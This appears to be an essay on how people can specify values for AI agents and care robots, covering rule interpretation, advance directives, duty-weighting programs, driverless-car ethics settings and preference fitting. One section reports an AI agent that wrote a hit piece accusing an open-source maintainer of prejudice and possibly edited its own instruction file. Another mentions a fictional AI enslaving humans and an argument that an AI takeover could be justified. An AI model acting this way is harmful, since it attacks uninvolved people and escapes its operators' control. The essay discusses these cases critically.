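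Badea and Artus think that people interpret rules using values the rules don't state. American football players once invented the flying wedge, a tactic in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. It was very effective, and no rule forbade it. The game's authorities banned it because it was dangerous and made the game a contest of brute strength that was boring to play and watch. The rulebook had never mentioned skill or flair, and people may not have realised how much they valued these until the wedge threatened them. Similarly, an owner may not realise what she means by "polite" until her voicebot wishes a recently widowed person a fantastic weekend.

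This uses only half of what Wittgenstein wrote. He also held that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp by following or breaking the rule. Drivers stop at a red light without first choosing between theories of what red means. They share a way of life, as McDowell's pupil and her teacher do.

So a rule can have endless possible readings, yet a reader who tends to apply rules to new cases much as the writer does is unlikely to misread it.

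The harm from a misreading depends on what the machine can do. Badea and Artus propose a "Law of Interpretative Exposure", according to which the risk is proportional to the machine's causal connection to the world. They measure neither quantity, so their argument doesn't support exact proportionality, but they are surely right that the risk rises with the connection. A chess program that picks an unexpected strategy can't hurt anyone, while a voicebot that misinterprets politeness can end one of its owner's friendships.

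Their remedy, which they call "Show, not Tell", is to build the machine around values such as honesty and correct it until it acts in the spirit of those values. They also recommend relational values, such as being trusted by a particular person, because that person can report whether she trusts the machine. This suits a proxy well, since it makes the owner's opinion the standard. But a machine can gain her trust by being honest or by telling her what she wants to hear, and she may not be able to tell which it has done.

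### Strict, flexible and learned meanings

The designer has to decide how much freedom a machine gets in interpreting its rules. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that all three of the designer's options go wrong.

The designer can give each word a strict definition. Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means is vague, so a cautious designer might define it as a ban on starting to use physical force against anyone. A robot following that rule couldn't drag a man off an unsafe bridge. The designer can add an exception for rescues, but other cases will need exceptions too, and people disagree about which ones to include.

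A designer who wants to avoid this rigidity can let the machine choose between several readings of a rule. People make such choices all the time, sometimes with horrible results. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches someone he despises drown and tells himself that he only failed to help the man, and didn't kill him. In the film *I, Robot*, the computer VIKI may not allow human beings to come to harm. Since free people keep harming one another, it sets out to enslave them for their own protection. The designer could exclude that reading in advance, but Arvan thinks this might be a mistake too. He would consider it morally required for the machine to take control temporarily if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone.

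The last option is to let the machine learn what moral words mean from how people behave. It will then learn from their worst behaviour too, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did, and its developers can't reliably predict how it will treat a new case. Frequent agreement with people doesn't make such a machine safe. GenEth, a program that generalises from ethicists' verdicts, agreed with a sample of five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 test questions. Arvan objects that the questions were easy, and that VIKI, the AI in the film *I, Robot*, also seems to agree with people almost always until it decides to enslave them.

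Much of this argument rests on disagreement between people. Kant's interpreters dispute what counts as using someone merely as a means, so no definition will satisfy them all, but a single owner doesn't have to satisfy them. The strict definition is still a problem for her if she would want the robot to drag the man to safety, even when everyone else agrees with her.

Arvan's own solution is less useful to Klenk's vegetarian. He argues that people settle what moral words cover by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with each other. A machine with similar abilities and motives could then keep to the range of readings that its moral community permits. This might well prevent a household robot from doing anything monstrous, but it would not determine which restaurant to pick for the vegetarian, because her community permits both readings.

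### Living wills

Medicine offers some evidence of how often written instructions fail when a sensible reader applies them, which philosophers' examples can't show. Doctors and lawyers have long encouraged people to write advance directives, documents about the care a person wants if she becomes unable to decide for herself. One kind, the living will, gives instructions, while another, the durable power of attorney, names someone who will decide. The reader of a living will is a human being, often the patient's husband or daughter, who is much more likely than a robot vacuum cleaner to apply her words as she meant them.

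Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills do not and cannot achieve their purpose. They find failures at every stage needed for a living will to work. A person must have one, decide what treatment she would want, and state it accurately. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand it and act on it.

A settings file would do better at some of these stages, since the robot always has the file and will follow the instructions as it interprets them. But the owner still has to decide what she wants and put it into words. In Relias Media's *New report*, Schneider remarks that people have trouble predicting which snacks they will want next week, and asks why they should be better at predicting what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced.

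Words that seem clear in a lawyer's office may not be clear in intensive care. Someone who refuses "heroic measures" may have been picturing months on a ventilator, but her doctor may have to decide whether to put her on one for two days, after which she would probably recover. "There's always a question of what exactly the person meant", the bioethicist John Lantos told American Medical News (2009).

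Fagerlin and Schneider don't want to abolish living wills. They can imagine recommending them to patients whose medical situation is plain and crisis imminent, presumably because these patients have much less to foresee. Fagerlin and Schneider also accept durable powers of attorney, which replace written instructions with a person's judgement.

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) reports the most direct test of whether writing a directive helps, a randomised trial of 401 outpatients aged 65 or older. Each patient had chosen a surrogate to make decisions on their behalf, usually a spouse or child. The surrogate predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine imagined illnesses, and the researchers compared these 36 predictions with the patient's own answers.

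Ditto and his colleagues randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, the surrogates saw no directive. In the other four, they first read a directive the patient had filled in, which contained either choices about particular medical scenarios or a more general statement of the patient's values. For each kind of directive, the surrogates in one of the two groups also discussed it with the patient.

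None of the four interventions significantly improved the surrogates' accuracy for any treatment or illness. With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial may have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one. The format made no difference either, which counts against the idea that stating broad values will work where specific rules fail, or the reverse.

The discussions made pairs in which the patient had no directive before the trial feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. They also made these pairs more comfortable about the decisions, but did not make the predictions more accurate. An owner who writes instructions for her robot may likewise feel that it understands her better, even if it predicts her wishes no more accurately.

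Surrogates are not very accurate. Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006) summarises a systematic review of 16 studies in which surrogates agreed with patients 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no guesses. All the studies used hypothetical situations, so accuracy may differ in real ones.

The directives may still have contained useful information. After forty years of marriage, a wife may already know everything her husband wrote in his. In the same issue of the journal that published the trial, Kristen Coppola, Ditto and others reported that directives did not help patients' relatives or regular doctors predict the patients' wishes, but could help hospital doctors who did not know them. A new robot doesn't know its owner either, so it may gain more from a written file than a spouse would,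 though it would start out knowing much less about the owner.

### A file called SOUL.md

People who run AI agents now write instructions of this kind in ordinary English. OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model act on its own, on a schedule, using its own online accounts. At the start of each session it loads a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and principles. In February 2026 one of these agents publicly attacked a stranger, and its anonymous operator later released its SOUL.md file.

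The stranger was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent proposed a small speed improvement for a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh saw that an AI had written the code and rejected it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice.

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account in several instalments, reprints the file. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech, and refuse to stand down when it is right. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

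The operator described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it went up. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it only to act more professional.

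Their statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This appears in the middle of a list of denials, so it is almost certainly missing a "not". Most readers will easily supply the word, but a reader that took each sentence literally would read this one as a confession.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had posed as an AI. According to an earlier instalment on The Shamblog, the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that software was doing the work. But the operator could have sent the agent messages during that time, and nobody else has seen its full logs. The odds are also the victim's own estimate, though he set out the evidence for each possibility at length.

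The 75% covers two explanations of how the file came to be so combative. The operator may have written it that way, since some lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" Or the agent may have edited the file itself, as the file's last lines invited it to do. Many of the lines look like AI writing, and the operator did not know when the ones about free speech and not standing down were added. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some lines and the agent changed and added others under loose supervision, which would mean that nobody chose the rules as a whole.

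Most people would probably say that the agent broke its only real rule. But "asshole" is about as open-textured as a word can be, and the other lines support a lenient reading. If a maintainer rejects good code out of prejudice, exposing him could count as calling things out. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the people who commented on the case took the agent's side.

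OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, at least in a version from two months later, also encourages the agent to have opinions, but its boundaries include asking before acting externally when in doubt and remembering that the agent is not the user's voice. Rathbun's file has neither line. An agent can follow a rule about asking first without deciding what makes someone an asshole, so the rule might have prevented the attack. But it would have worked only if the agent had been in doubt, and the operator had been telling the agent not to ask.

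### One file, several models

A single incident can't show how much a file like this affects an agent's behaviour. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment that tested this. The researchers ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents had different SOUL.md files, four ran on different language models, four had different operating rules, and one was a control with the default settings. The researchers did not let any agent edit its own SOUL.md, to avoid the kind of drift that Shambaugh had described.

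The files had large effects. An agent called Oracle, which was supposed to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one called Explainer averaged 261. Contrarian used phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree" and "however", about 33 times per hundred sentences, compared with 11 for the control.

So people can steer an agent's style with a page of plain English. But Wilson and colleagues measured style by counting words and phrases. They did not examine whether the agents behaved decently or as each file's writer intended. An instruction such as "speak rarely" leaves little open, and anyone can check whether an agent has followed it. They also ran only one agent per file, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

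These agents all had the same default file, which describes the ideal assistant as "Concise when needed, thorough when it matters", but their posts and comments averaged 216 words with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Either length might be what the writer of that line had in mind. MJ Rathbun's operator had been switching between models from several companies, so the agent may not have applied "Don't be an asshole" in a single way.

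### Common usage and the owner's usage

Designers who wanted a machine to be respectful once had to define "respectful" in terms a program could check. A language model can apply the word without a definition because its training text contains countless examples of how people use it. Those examples also reflect many of the exceptions that are hard to capture in a strict definition. A care robot that runs on such a model can work out that a ban on using force still allows it to catch a falling patient, and nobody has to tell it that an ambulance may enter a park where vehicles are banned.

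This answers much of Badea and Artus's worry and much of Arvan's objection to strict meanings. The model generalizes from familiar cases much as people do. But it follows common usage, and an owner may understand a word differently.

Suppose two women each give their own robot the rule "be respectful to my mother." One thinks respect means using her mother's title and never contradicting her. The other thinks it means telling her mother frankly that she should stop driving. If the robots have the same model and no other information about what the women want, they will treat both mothers alike, and at least one daughter will not get what she meant.

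Besides common usage, the model's interpretation of "respectful" depends on how its developer trained it further, using people's ratings of its answers and often principles that the company wrote. If the raters preferred gentle answers to frank ones, the model will tend to interpret "respectful" as gentle. The daughter who wants frankness can't see this from the word in her file.

She can add detail, such as "tell her the truth about her driving, but not in front of visitors". This leaves less open, but it covers only driving, and her mother has also started lending money to a man from her bridge club. A few examples of remarks that the daughter would find respectful or disrespectful might help more, as "Show, not Tell" suggests, since the model can pick up a pattern that she can't define. A constitution, a longer list of principles like those some users can choose for their model, would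 give the model more context, but it would still have to interpret the principles.

The robot's behaviour may also change even if the daughter doesn't edit her file. If the manufacturer replaces the model, the new one may be a little blunter or more deferential under the same instruction, and her mother will probably notice before the daughter does.

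## How conflicting values are weighed

Suppose the daughter who wants frankness gives her mother's robot two rules, "tell her the truth" and "don't upset her". Each is clear enough, and on most days the robot can follow both. Then her mother, who is no longer fit to drive, asks the robot whether she still is. Saying no will upset her, and saying yes would be a lie. If the robot changes the subject, she will guess the answer and be upset anyway.

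The daughter has switched on both truth and kindness, so the switches can't determine which rule the robot should follow when the two conflict. A menu of nine rules has 36 pairs that might conflict. She could put her rules in a strict order, so that the robot always keeps the higher one, but that ignores how much is at stake. The robot would have to tell her mother that her new haircut is a mistake if truth ranked higher, and let her keep driving if kindness did. The daughter presumably wants kindness about hair and truth about driving, so she has to tell the robot the weight of each value, meaning how much it counts against the other when both cannot be satisfied.

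### Ross's refusal to rank duties

W. D. Ross thought that nobody can state the weights of conflicting values in advance. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930) lists seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends for one's own wrongs, returning favours, seeing that others get what they deserve, doing good, not doing harm, and improving oneself. Ross allowed that the list might need changing.

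Ross did say how some conflicts should be resolved. He thought that a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the promise to help the victims of an accident, though he should feel some compunction and make it up to the friend. But if keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, Ross thought that the man should keep it, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it.

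Ross did not say how much more one duty weighs than another. He offered a few rules of thumb, such as that avoiding harm usually matters more than doing good, but otherwise relied on judgement. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* quotes him as saying that one has to study the situation until one forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the others. An owner who agreed with Ross could give her robot the list of duties but not their weights, because she would not know which duty was weightier until she looked at the case.

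### Adding up pleasure

Computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson object in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that leaving conflicts between duties to judgement lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, because they can always call the duty that supports it the most important one. They wanted a procedure that a machine could follow.

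Their first program, Jeremy, has only one value, so it has no conflicting duties to weigh. It applies Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each act and each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be (scored from −2 to 2) and how likely it is (scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two scores, adds up the products for each act, and recommends the act with the highest total.

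The daughter might try Jeremy on the question about driving. If the robot tells the truth, her mother will very likely be very unhappy (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6) and the daughter will very likely be somewhat relieved (1 × 0.8 = 0.8), for a total of −0.8. If the robot keeps quiet, her mother may enjoy driving to the bridge club (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), the daughter will very likely worry (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), and there is a small chance that a cyclist gets hurt (−2 × 0.2 = −0.4), for a total of −0.7. Jeremy recommends keeping quiet because its total is slightly higher.

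This bad answer comes partly from the scale. Nothing can score below −2, so being run over counts as no worse than being told to stop driving. The answer also depends heavily on the daughter's guesses. If she thinks an accident is somewhat likely, the cyclist's score is −1 instead of −0.4, and Jeremy recommends telling the truth. Misselhorn, in *Machine Ethics in Care*, adds that users may underestimate the harm to others when they expect to benefit themselves.

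Jeremy would also be a poor proxy for its user, because the user enters only the facts and the program judges them by Bentham's utilitarianism. The daughter may think she owes her mother the truth even if telling it makes everybody less happy. The Andersons gave up on the theory for a similar reason. It can justify violating one person's rights whenever doing so increases total happiness.

Other machines with a single aim have the same weakness. Christopher Cloos proposed the Utilibot, a household robot that would promote its user's health by continuously monitoring measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. Misselhorn points out that the proposal doesn't address the user's privacy.

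### Four verdicts and a principle

The Andersons' next program, MedEthEx, advises health workers only on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores both options on each duty, from −2 if the option seriously violates the duty to +2 if it satisfies the duty as fully as possible.

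Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes it is fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands their situation and is free from outside pressure and from things such as pain, irrational fears and values that are likely to change.

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases, shown here with their scores for harm, good and autonomy, in that order:

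| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Correct act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
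| Simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The man who refuses the antibiotic will probably die without it. The ethicists judge that accepting his refusal is correct, because the decision is fully his own and concerns his own body. Simply adding up the scores would instead favor trying again to persuade him, which gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, while accepting gets −2 − 2 + 2 = −2.

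Giving autonomy more weight does not solve the problem. Let *h* be the weight for avoiding harm, *g* for doing good and *a* for autonomy. Accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal scores higher only if 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*, and trying again with the cancer patient scores higher only if 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*. So *a* must be more than four-thirds of *h* + *g* and also less than *h* + *g*, which is impossible if the weights are positive.

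MedEthEx therefore learns thresholds instead of weights. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The program compares the two acts by subtracting their scores. For the antibiotic patient, accepting the refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than challenging it (2 minus −1), and the program learned that a 3-point lead on autonomy is enough to justify accepting, however much harm follows. It learned four such rules, which together amount to the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

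The principle also gave the correct answer in the other 14 possible cases. There are 18 in all, because harm and benefit can each be at stake to three degrees, and a refusal is either fully autonomous or not. A single threshold decides the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous, which makes the result less impressive. The result is also not an independent test, because the team took the correct answers from a book by two bioethicists and from its own ethicist.

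Still, according to Misselhorn, the Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before. If they are right, the program produced a principle that fits the ethicists' verdicts but that the ethicists had not stated themselves. Most people in Hauser's experiments were likewise unable to state a principle that fit their own verdicts.

But much of the moral judgement lies in assigning the scores. Somebody had to decide that the religious man's refusal was fully autonomous. If his daughter regarded his religion as an irrational fear, she would score accepting his refusal as +1 instead of +2, and under the same principle the health worker would keep trying.

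Whether any set of weights can give the correct answer in every case also depends on the scores. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 4 for harm, 2 for good and 3 for autonomy would give the correct answer in all 18 cases. So an owner who says that autonomy matters three-quarters as much as harm gives the robot very little guidance unless she also says what counts as one unit of each.

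The Andersons used the same principle in EthEl, a system that reminds old people to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal to relatives or a doctor. Somebody enters the greatest harm that missing a dose could cause and how long that would take, and does the same for the benefit of taking it. The scores change as the hours pass, so EthEl can wait longer to report a refused mild painkiller than a refused heart drug. The Andersons also tried the procedure on Nao, a robot that can bring patients their pills.

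A later program, GenEth, also works out which duties are relevant, through a dialogue with an ethicist, and it produced a different principle. As Misselhorn reports it, one act is preferable to another if it scores at least 1 higher on avoiding harm or at least 3 higher on benefit. It is also preferable if it scores no more than 1 lower on avoiding harm, no more than 3 lower on benefit and no more than 1 lower on autonomy. A machine following this principle notifies the doctor whenever a missed dose would do any harm, even if the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. This does not necessarily contradict MedEthEx, because telling a doctor is different from pressing the patient, but it means that a balance that suits one kind of act may be wrong for another.

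### Whose weights the machine should use

Misselhorn thinks three duties are too few for a care robot. They do not separate physical health from psychological wellbeing, and it is unclear whether they cover dignity, privacy, company or play. The Andersons could add more duties, but each new one with three levels would triple the number of cases, and five more would bring it to 4,374. Misselhorn also doubts whether these values can be quantified and offset against each other.

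She also questions who has the authority to set the weights. She follows John Rawls in thinking that reasonable people can agree on the relevant considerations and still weigh them differently, partly because they have lived different lives. If so, it is paternalistic for a group of ethicists to fix the weights for a patient whose own care is at stake. The resulting rule is also the same for everyone, even if one patient cares more about her independence and another about her safety.

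In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons' 2011 argument that ordinary human beings "are not likely to be the best judges" of how to behave in ethical dilemmas, because expertise comes from long and deep thought. The Andersons want machines to decide only where ethicists agree, and to leave disputed cases to people. More recently they have given some weight to public opinion gathered online, but Misselhorn replies that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

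Hooker and Kim object that ethicists' intuitions are not much better than other people's. Their evidence is indirect, since the review they cite compared what ethicists believe with how they behave. They also argue that no fixed score for violating autonomy can be right. Suppose a company falsely testifies that a manager committed fraud, and her imprisonment benefits 10,000 shareholders by one point each. The violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, but if there were only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. This is a good argument against adding scores, but MedEthEx doesn't add them. Its autonomy threshold could protect the manager however many shareholders there were, but it would also protect her if 10,000 lives depended on her going to prison.

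A morality menu needs the owner's verdicts rather than an expert's, and the Andersons' method could use them. The daughter could judge the four cases herself, and if she thinks anyone refusing a life-saving antibiotic deserves one more attempt at persuasion, the program would learn a different principle. Misselhorn's module for care robots would also learn from its user.

### A dial for self-driving cars

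Judging and scoring cases takes some effort, so an owner might prefer a single dial. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose one for self-driving cars that can't avoid an accident. The simplest version has three settings. The car sacrifices its passenger to save other people in altruistic mode, sacrifices other people to save its passenger in egoistic mode, and minimises the number of deaths in impartial mode.

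In reality the car would know only the probabilities, so they also describe a continuous version. The passenger chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1 as the weight of her own life, and a stranger's life then has the weight 1 − *x*. For each possible course, the car calculates:

expected disutility = weight of the life at risk × probability of death

The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying and takes the course with the lower result. At a setting of 0.6, the passenger's weight is 0.6 and the pedestrian's is 0.4, so the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much. Suppose swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving comes to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is 0.7 instead, driving on comes to 0.28, and the car drives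 on, even though this is more likely to kill someone than swerving is.

Few people could tell from the number on the dial what they are agreeing to. It becomes clearer if the pedestrian will certainly die unless the car swerves. The car then swerves only if the passenger's risk is less than (1 − *x*)/*x*:

| Setting | How many strangers' lives hers is worth | Risk of her own death above which the car kills the pedestrian |
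|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

A woman who sets the knob to 0.95 because she wants to be fairly safe has told her car to kill a pedestrian rather than expose her to a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal and think each legal system would have to decide how much selfishness to allow.

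The knob sets the weights but not the method of combining them. Suppose that driving on gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. If the car adds up the risks, it compares 0.9 with 1.8 and drives on. Derek Leben has proposed a method, based on Rawls, that protects whoever would be worst off, so a car using it would compare 0.9 with 0.6 and swerve. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but an owner who agreed with Leben could not use the knob to choose his method.

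She also can't use it to say that killing is worse than letting die. Contissa and colleagues argue that because the passenger chooses the setting beforehand, the law should not distinguish between letting the car run on and steering it into someone. Yet the distinction between acting and failing to act may be the one owners can state best, as it was for the people in the Cushman experiment.

### Whether owners should set it

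Lin worried that users would bear sole responsibility for their settings, and added that an injury "may be premeditated if it's foreseen". A passenger who set the knob to 0.95 may have had days to consider the choice, whereas a driver who swerves into a cyclist has half a second.

Contissa and colleagues accept that responsibility would shift to the user, and they see an advantage in this. In many legal systems, people who kill to save their own lives can plead necessity. The passenger may have this defence, but a programmer who decides in advance that the car should save her may not, since his own life is not in danger. Contissa and colleagues are less sure the defence would apply if she valued her life at 99 times a stranger's and the car let the stranger die to spare her a 2% risk. They expect selfish passengers would pay higher insurance premiums, and if the knob offered an illegal setting,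 the manufacturer would be liable as well.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners of autonomous vehicles should not be able to choose their cars' ethics settings. Bracanović summarises their case, which is a prisoner's dilemma, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. Suppose a selfish setting lowers an owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million but adds a total of two in a million to other people's risk. Every owner does better by choosing it, whatever the others do. But if all of them choose it, each owner's risk rises by two in a million because of the other cars and falls by only one in a million because of her own. Gogoll and Müller expect even unselfish owners to switch once they notice that others are taking advantage of them. They want the state to require a single setting that minimises harm to everyone.

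In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues found that people wanted driverless cars in general to minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a different pattern in a survey in Britain and Japan. Most Japanese respondents wanted the cars to give priority to pedestrians, while British respondents were divided. Whichever setting was made compulsory, fewer people said they would buy a driverless car than when the question mentioned no setting. If driverless cars prevent many accidents, a rule that puts people off buying them could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But the purchases were hypothetical, and people may care less about the setting once they have seen the price.

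Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings because, he argues, either way somebody programs the car to use one person merely as a means of saving another. He would have cars follow no rules for choosing between lives. A German government commission had already declared that nobody may offset human lives against each other. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, German law also forbids these cars to consider personal characteristics when they can't avoid endangering someone, but it doesn't specify whether jaywalking counts as one.

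These arguments differ on what should replace the owner's dial, but they all depend on the danger to people who never agreed to her setting. So they give no reason to stop a patient from weighing her own privacy against her own safety.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

Even when the choice affects only herself, an owner may be wrong about her weights. Psychologists' standard check is to show someone many cases that differ on several factors, ask for a judgement on each, and use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements. According to Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), hundreds of studies have shown that this gives useful models of people's judgements, even if nobody does these calculations in their head. The method also measures the variation in the judgements that the factors don't explain, which shows how inconsistent the person is.

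In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared these fitted weights with the ones people said they used. The judgements typically depended on a few major factors, but people underestimated how much they relied on these and overestimated the importance of minor ones.

Suppose a care robot has to decide whether to call a woman at night when her mother seems confused. The daughter divides 100 points among the values involved, giving 40 to her mother's safety, 30 to her mother's privacy, 20 to her mother's wishes and 10 to her own sleep. But her answers to fifty example cases might fit weights of 80, 15, 5 and 0 much better. A robot using her stated weights would then not call on some nights when she would have wanted it to.

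Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could pick out their own policy, the set of weights fitted to their judgements, from a collection that included other people's, even when they could not state it. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test, in which 32 British family doctors found it no easier to identify the prescribing policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. If the stated policies were a much better record of how the doctors saw their own practice than the fitted ones, the doctors should have recognised them more easily.

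People may seem to lack insight partly because of the way researchers ask. If the daughter always wants a call when her mother is near the stairs, and otherwise thinks only about privacy, no division of 100 points will describe her correctly. In the experiments reported in *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, participants could report either the weights they thought they had used or that they had followed a simple shortcut. The researchers compared both kinds of report with models fitted to the participants' choices.

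Most of this research was not about moral judgements, but a designer could still use it. Doherty and colleagues say that people learn complex tasks much better when they are shown their own fitted weights than when they are told the outcomes. The daughter could look at the weights fitted to her answers and change any she disagrees with. But the people surveyed in the park defended reversed answers because they thought the answers were their own, so the designer should mix her weights with other people's and see whether she can pick out her own.

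### Values with no exchange rate

Some people may have no weights for their conflicting values. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Sartre's young man, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance, may think that neither option is better. If he found them exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as warmer boots from the Resistance, should decide the matter. He would surely still be torn, so the options seem to be neither equal nor ranked. Joseph Raz, among others, has defended incommensurability with an argument of this kind.

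A sceptic can reply that the young man does give each value a definite weight and just hasn't worked out what it is. Once he acts, an observer could infer from his choice which value weighed more. But the choice might show only what he did that morning. If he could as easily have chosen the other way, a number inferred from his choice would not describe a standard he already held.

Other people could name a rate but think it wrong to have one. Raz observed that many people who would spend a month away from their partner for work would be indignant if offered money just to stay away. The daughter may likewise refuse to say how many euros a month her mother's dignity is worth, because she thinks a good daughter doesn't put a price on it. She can still spend money on her mother's care and set a limit, as every family does.

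People who can't give an exact rate can still rule out many. Ross wouldn't break a promise for one extra unit of good, but he would break one to prevent a serious accident. An owner might be sure that her own life counts for at least as much as a stranger's and at most twice as much, which means a knob setting between 0.5 and 0.67. If swerving gives her a 0.3 chance of dying and driving on gives the pedestrian a 0.9 chance, every setting in that range makes the car swerve. If swerving instead gives her a 0.5 chance, the lower settings make it swerve and the higher ones make it drive on. When the range doesn't settle the choice, a care robot could phone its owner and ask, but a car about to hit somebody has to use a single number, which the manufacturer will have chosen.

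## Standards inferred from a person's choices

A daughter who does not know how many points out of 100 her mother's privacy deserves can probably still say whether she would want the robot to phone her on a particular night. Engineers can fit weights to answers like this, as psychologists do, and have a machine act on those weights, so the owner does not have to state a standard.

### From choices to weights

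The usual method is the pairwise comparison, in which a participant sees two options and says which should be chosen. Much of the research on moral choices uses the same dilemma, in which the participant decides which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differ in ways that many people have moral views about, such as how many children depend on them or how much they used to drink.

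The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such answers into numbers. It gives each option *i* a score *p*ᵢ and assumes that a person prefers option *i* to option *j* with the probability

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

If one patient's score is three times the other's, the person should choose that patient three times in four. To get weights, researchers assume that a patient's score depends on the patient's features. In the version used by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the differences between patients A and B:

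ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁ × (difference in feature 1) + β₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Each β is the weight of one feature. A computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

Suppose a woman sees four pairs of patients who are alike except that A would gain five more years of life than B, and she chooses A three times. The odds are 3 to 1, so the weight of five years is ln 3, or about 1.10. In three more pairs, the only difference is that A has one more child than B, and she chooses A twice. The odds are 2 to 1, so the weight of a child is ln 2, or about 0.69. In a new pair, A would gain ten more years than B, but B has three more children. The sum is 2 × 1.10 − 3 × 0.69 = 0.12, which means odds of 9 to 8, so the model predicts a 53% chance that she would choose A. These weights imply that three children almost balance ten years of life, which she has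 never said and might be surprised to hear.

(A real person would probably choose the patient with more to gain all four times. The best-fitting weight would then be infinite, which is one reason to use pairs that differ in several ways at once.)

With so few choices, a single answer matters a lot. If she had chosen A only twice in the first four pairs, the weight of five years would be zero, and the model would predict only an 11% chance of her choosing A in the new pair. Real surveys have many more questions, so one answer matters less. But whenever someone answers inconsistently, even if only because she is tired, the fitted weights shrink as if she cared less about the features.

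### Kidney exchange

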